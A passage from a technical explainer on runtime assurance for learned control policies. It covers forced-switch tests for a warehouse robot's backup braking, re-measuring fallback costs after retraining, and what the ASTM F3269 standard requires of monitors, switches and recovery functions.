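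Next, engineers can force switches at the edge of the recoverable region. At 1 metre per second, the decision module lets the policy drive until the robot is 0.43 metres from the rack. The test starts the robot at that distance and speed, lets it drive for one more period and then hands over to the brakes. The robot should stop just in time. If worn brakes slow it by only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 0.5 metres to stop but has 0.33 left, so it hits the padding in front of the rack. The proof would still be correct, but the test would have shown that the model is out of date. If the backup also nearly always succeeds in trials just outside the edge, the region is smaller than it needs to be.

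The backup's success rate in the probability calculation has to come from states where the monitor actually raised an alarm, not from these trials.

The next tests cover runs in which several subtasks break their contracts. If switches were independent, two or more would occur in about one delivery in 42, and all three in about one in 1,260, so a few hundred test deliveries may never include the worst case. Engineers can instead force each of the four possible combinations of two or more switches. In the most revealing test, they stall the driving policy until the last permitted moment, second 27 on the shared clock. The picking and carrying policies should then never get control, and the box should still reach the dock by second 300. Engineers should also log the battery charge and the robot's position at every handover, to check that each backup leaves the robot in a state from which the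 next subtask can begin.

After the policy changes, its success rate, the false-alarm rate, the detection rate and the completion times have to be measured again. The results of the forced switches at the edge stay valid because those switches test the backup and the model. Suppose retraining raises the policy's success rate from 0.95 to 0.99 and the alarm rates stay the same. A subtask then takes 21.0 seconds without the fallback and 23.9 with it, so the fallback adds 2.9 seconds, up from 1.5. The increase comes from the backup having fewer failures to shorten while false alarms remain as frequent as before.

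*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists what designers should report about a backup: its safe set, its authority over the machine, its longest delay, the states in which it stops and the sensors it depends on. The sensors are easy to forget, but listing them would reveal whether the backup shares a camera with the policy it is meant to replace.

### What the ASTM standard requires

Aviation has a written standard for this kind of system, F3269, which the international standards organisation ASTM first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), extends the idea to some aspects of manned aircraft and ground systems. In its terms, the learned policy is a "complex function" and the backup is a "recovery function". A safety monitor and a switch together act as the decision module, and an input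 manager checks sensor data before the other parts use it.

The standard sets out an architecture. To comply, designers derive requirements for their own system from it, add them to the specification of the aircraft or subsystem, and then verify and validate them there. A safety assessment determines how rigorously they must develop the monitor, the switch, the input manager and the recovery function. *ASTM F3269* by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, which describes the draft of the current edition, explains that these parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed, so a backup for a critical function cannot be cheap to develop.

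Their central requirement is that every operating point of the complex function has a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, designers have to add it or forbid operation at that point. If there are several monitors, they also need an order of priority so that the switch always receives one unambiguous command. One example is a cargo drone that has to stay inside a permitted area. If it crosses the boundary, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area.

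A marked-up comparison of the 2017 and 2021 editions of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* shows how the definitions have changed. Designers now set "predefined bounds", and any violation of them counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system, whichever part caused it. The monitor's thresholds have to lie inside these bounds. The 2017 edition opened with advice to manufacturers that no longer appears at the start of the 2021 edition. They were to minimise nuisance switches, which undermine users' confidence, and to treat repeated switches in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function is performing badly. The 2017 edition also divided the delay before a recovery into the time to process sensor data, the time to decide and the time for the recovery function to start acting. That division is still useful for finding out why a switch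 came too late.

ASTM says that being able to upgrade the complex function after approval saves money and time, but gives no figures. Its requirements cover safe limits but not task completion. A recovery function may keep the aircraft working in a reduced way or just bring it to a safe state, so a warehouse robot that stood still after every alarm could satisfy the coverage rule. The designers of the delivery task can apply the same rule but require the backup to reach the subtask's exit. A box on the floor is then a gap in coverage, and they have to either build a backup that can pick it up or fit the shelf with a rim that keeps it from falling.
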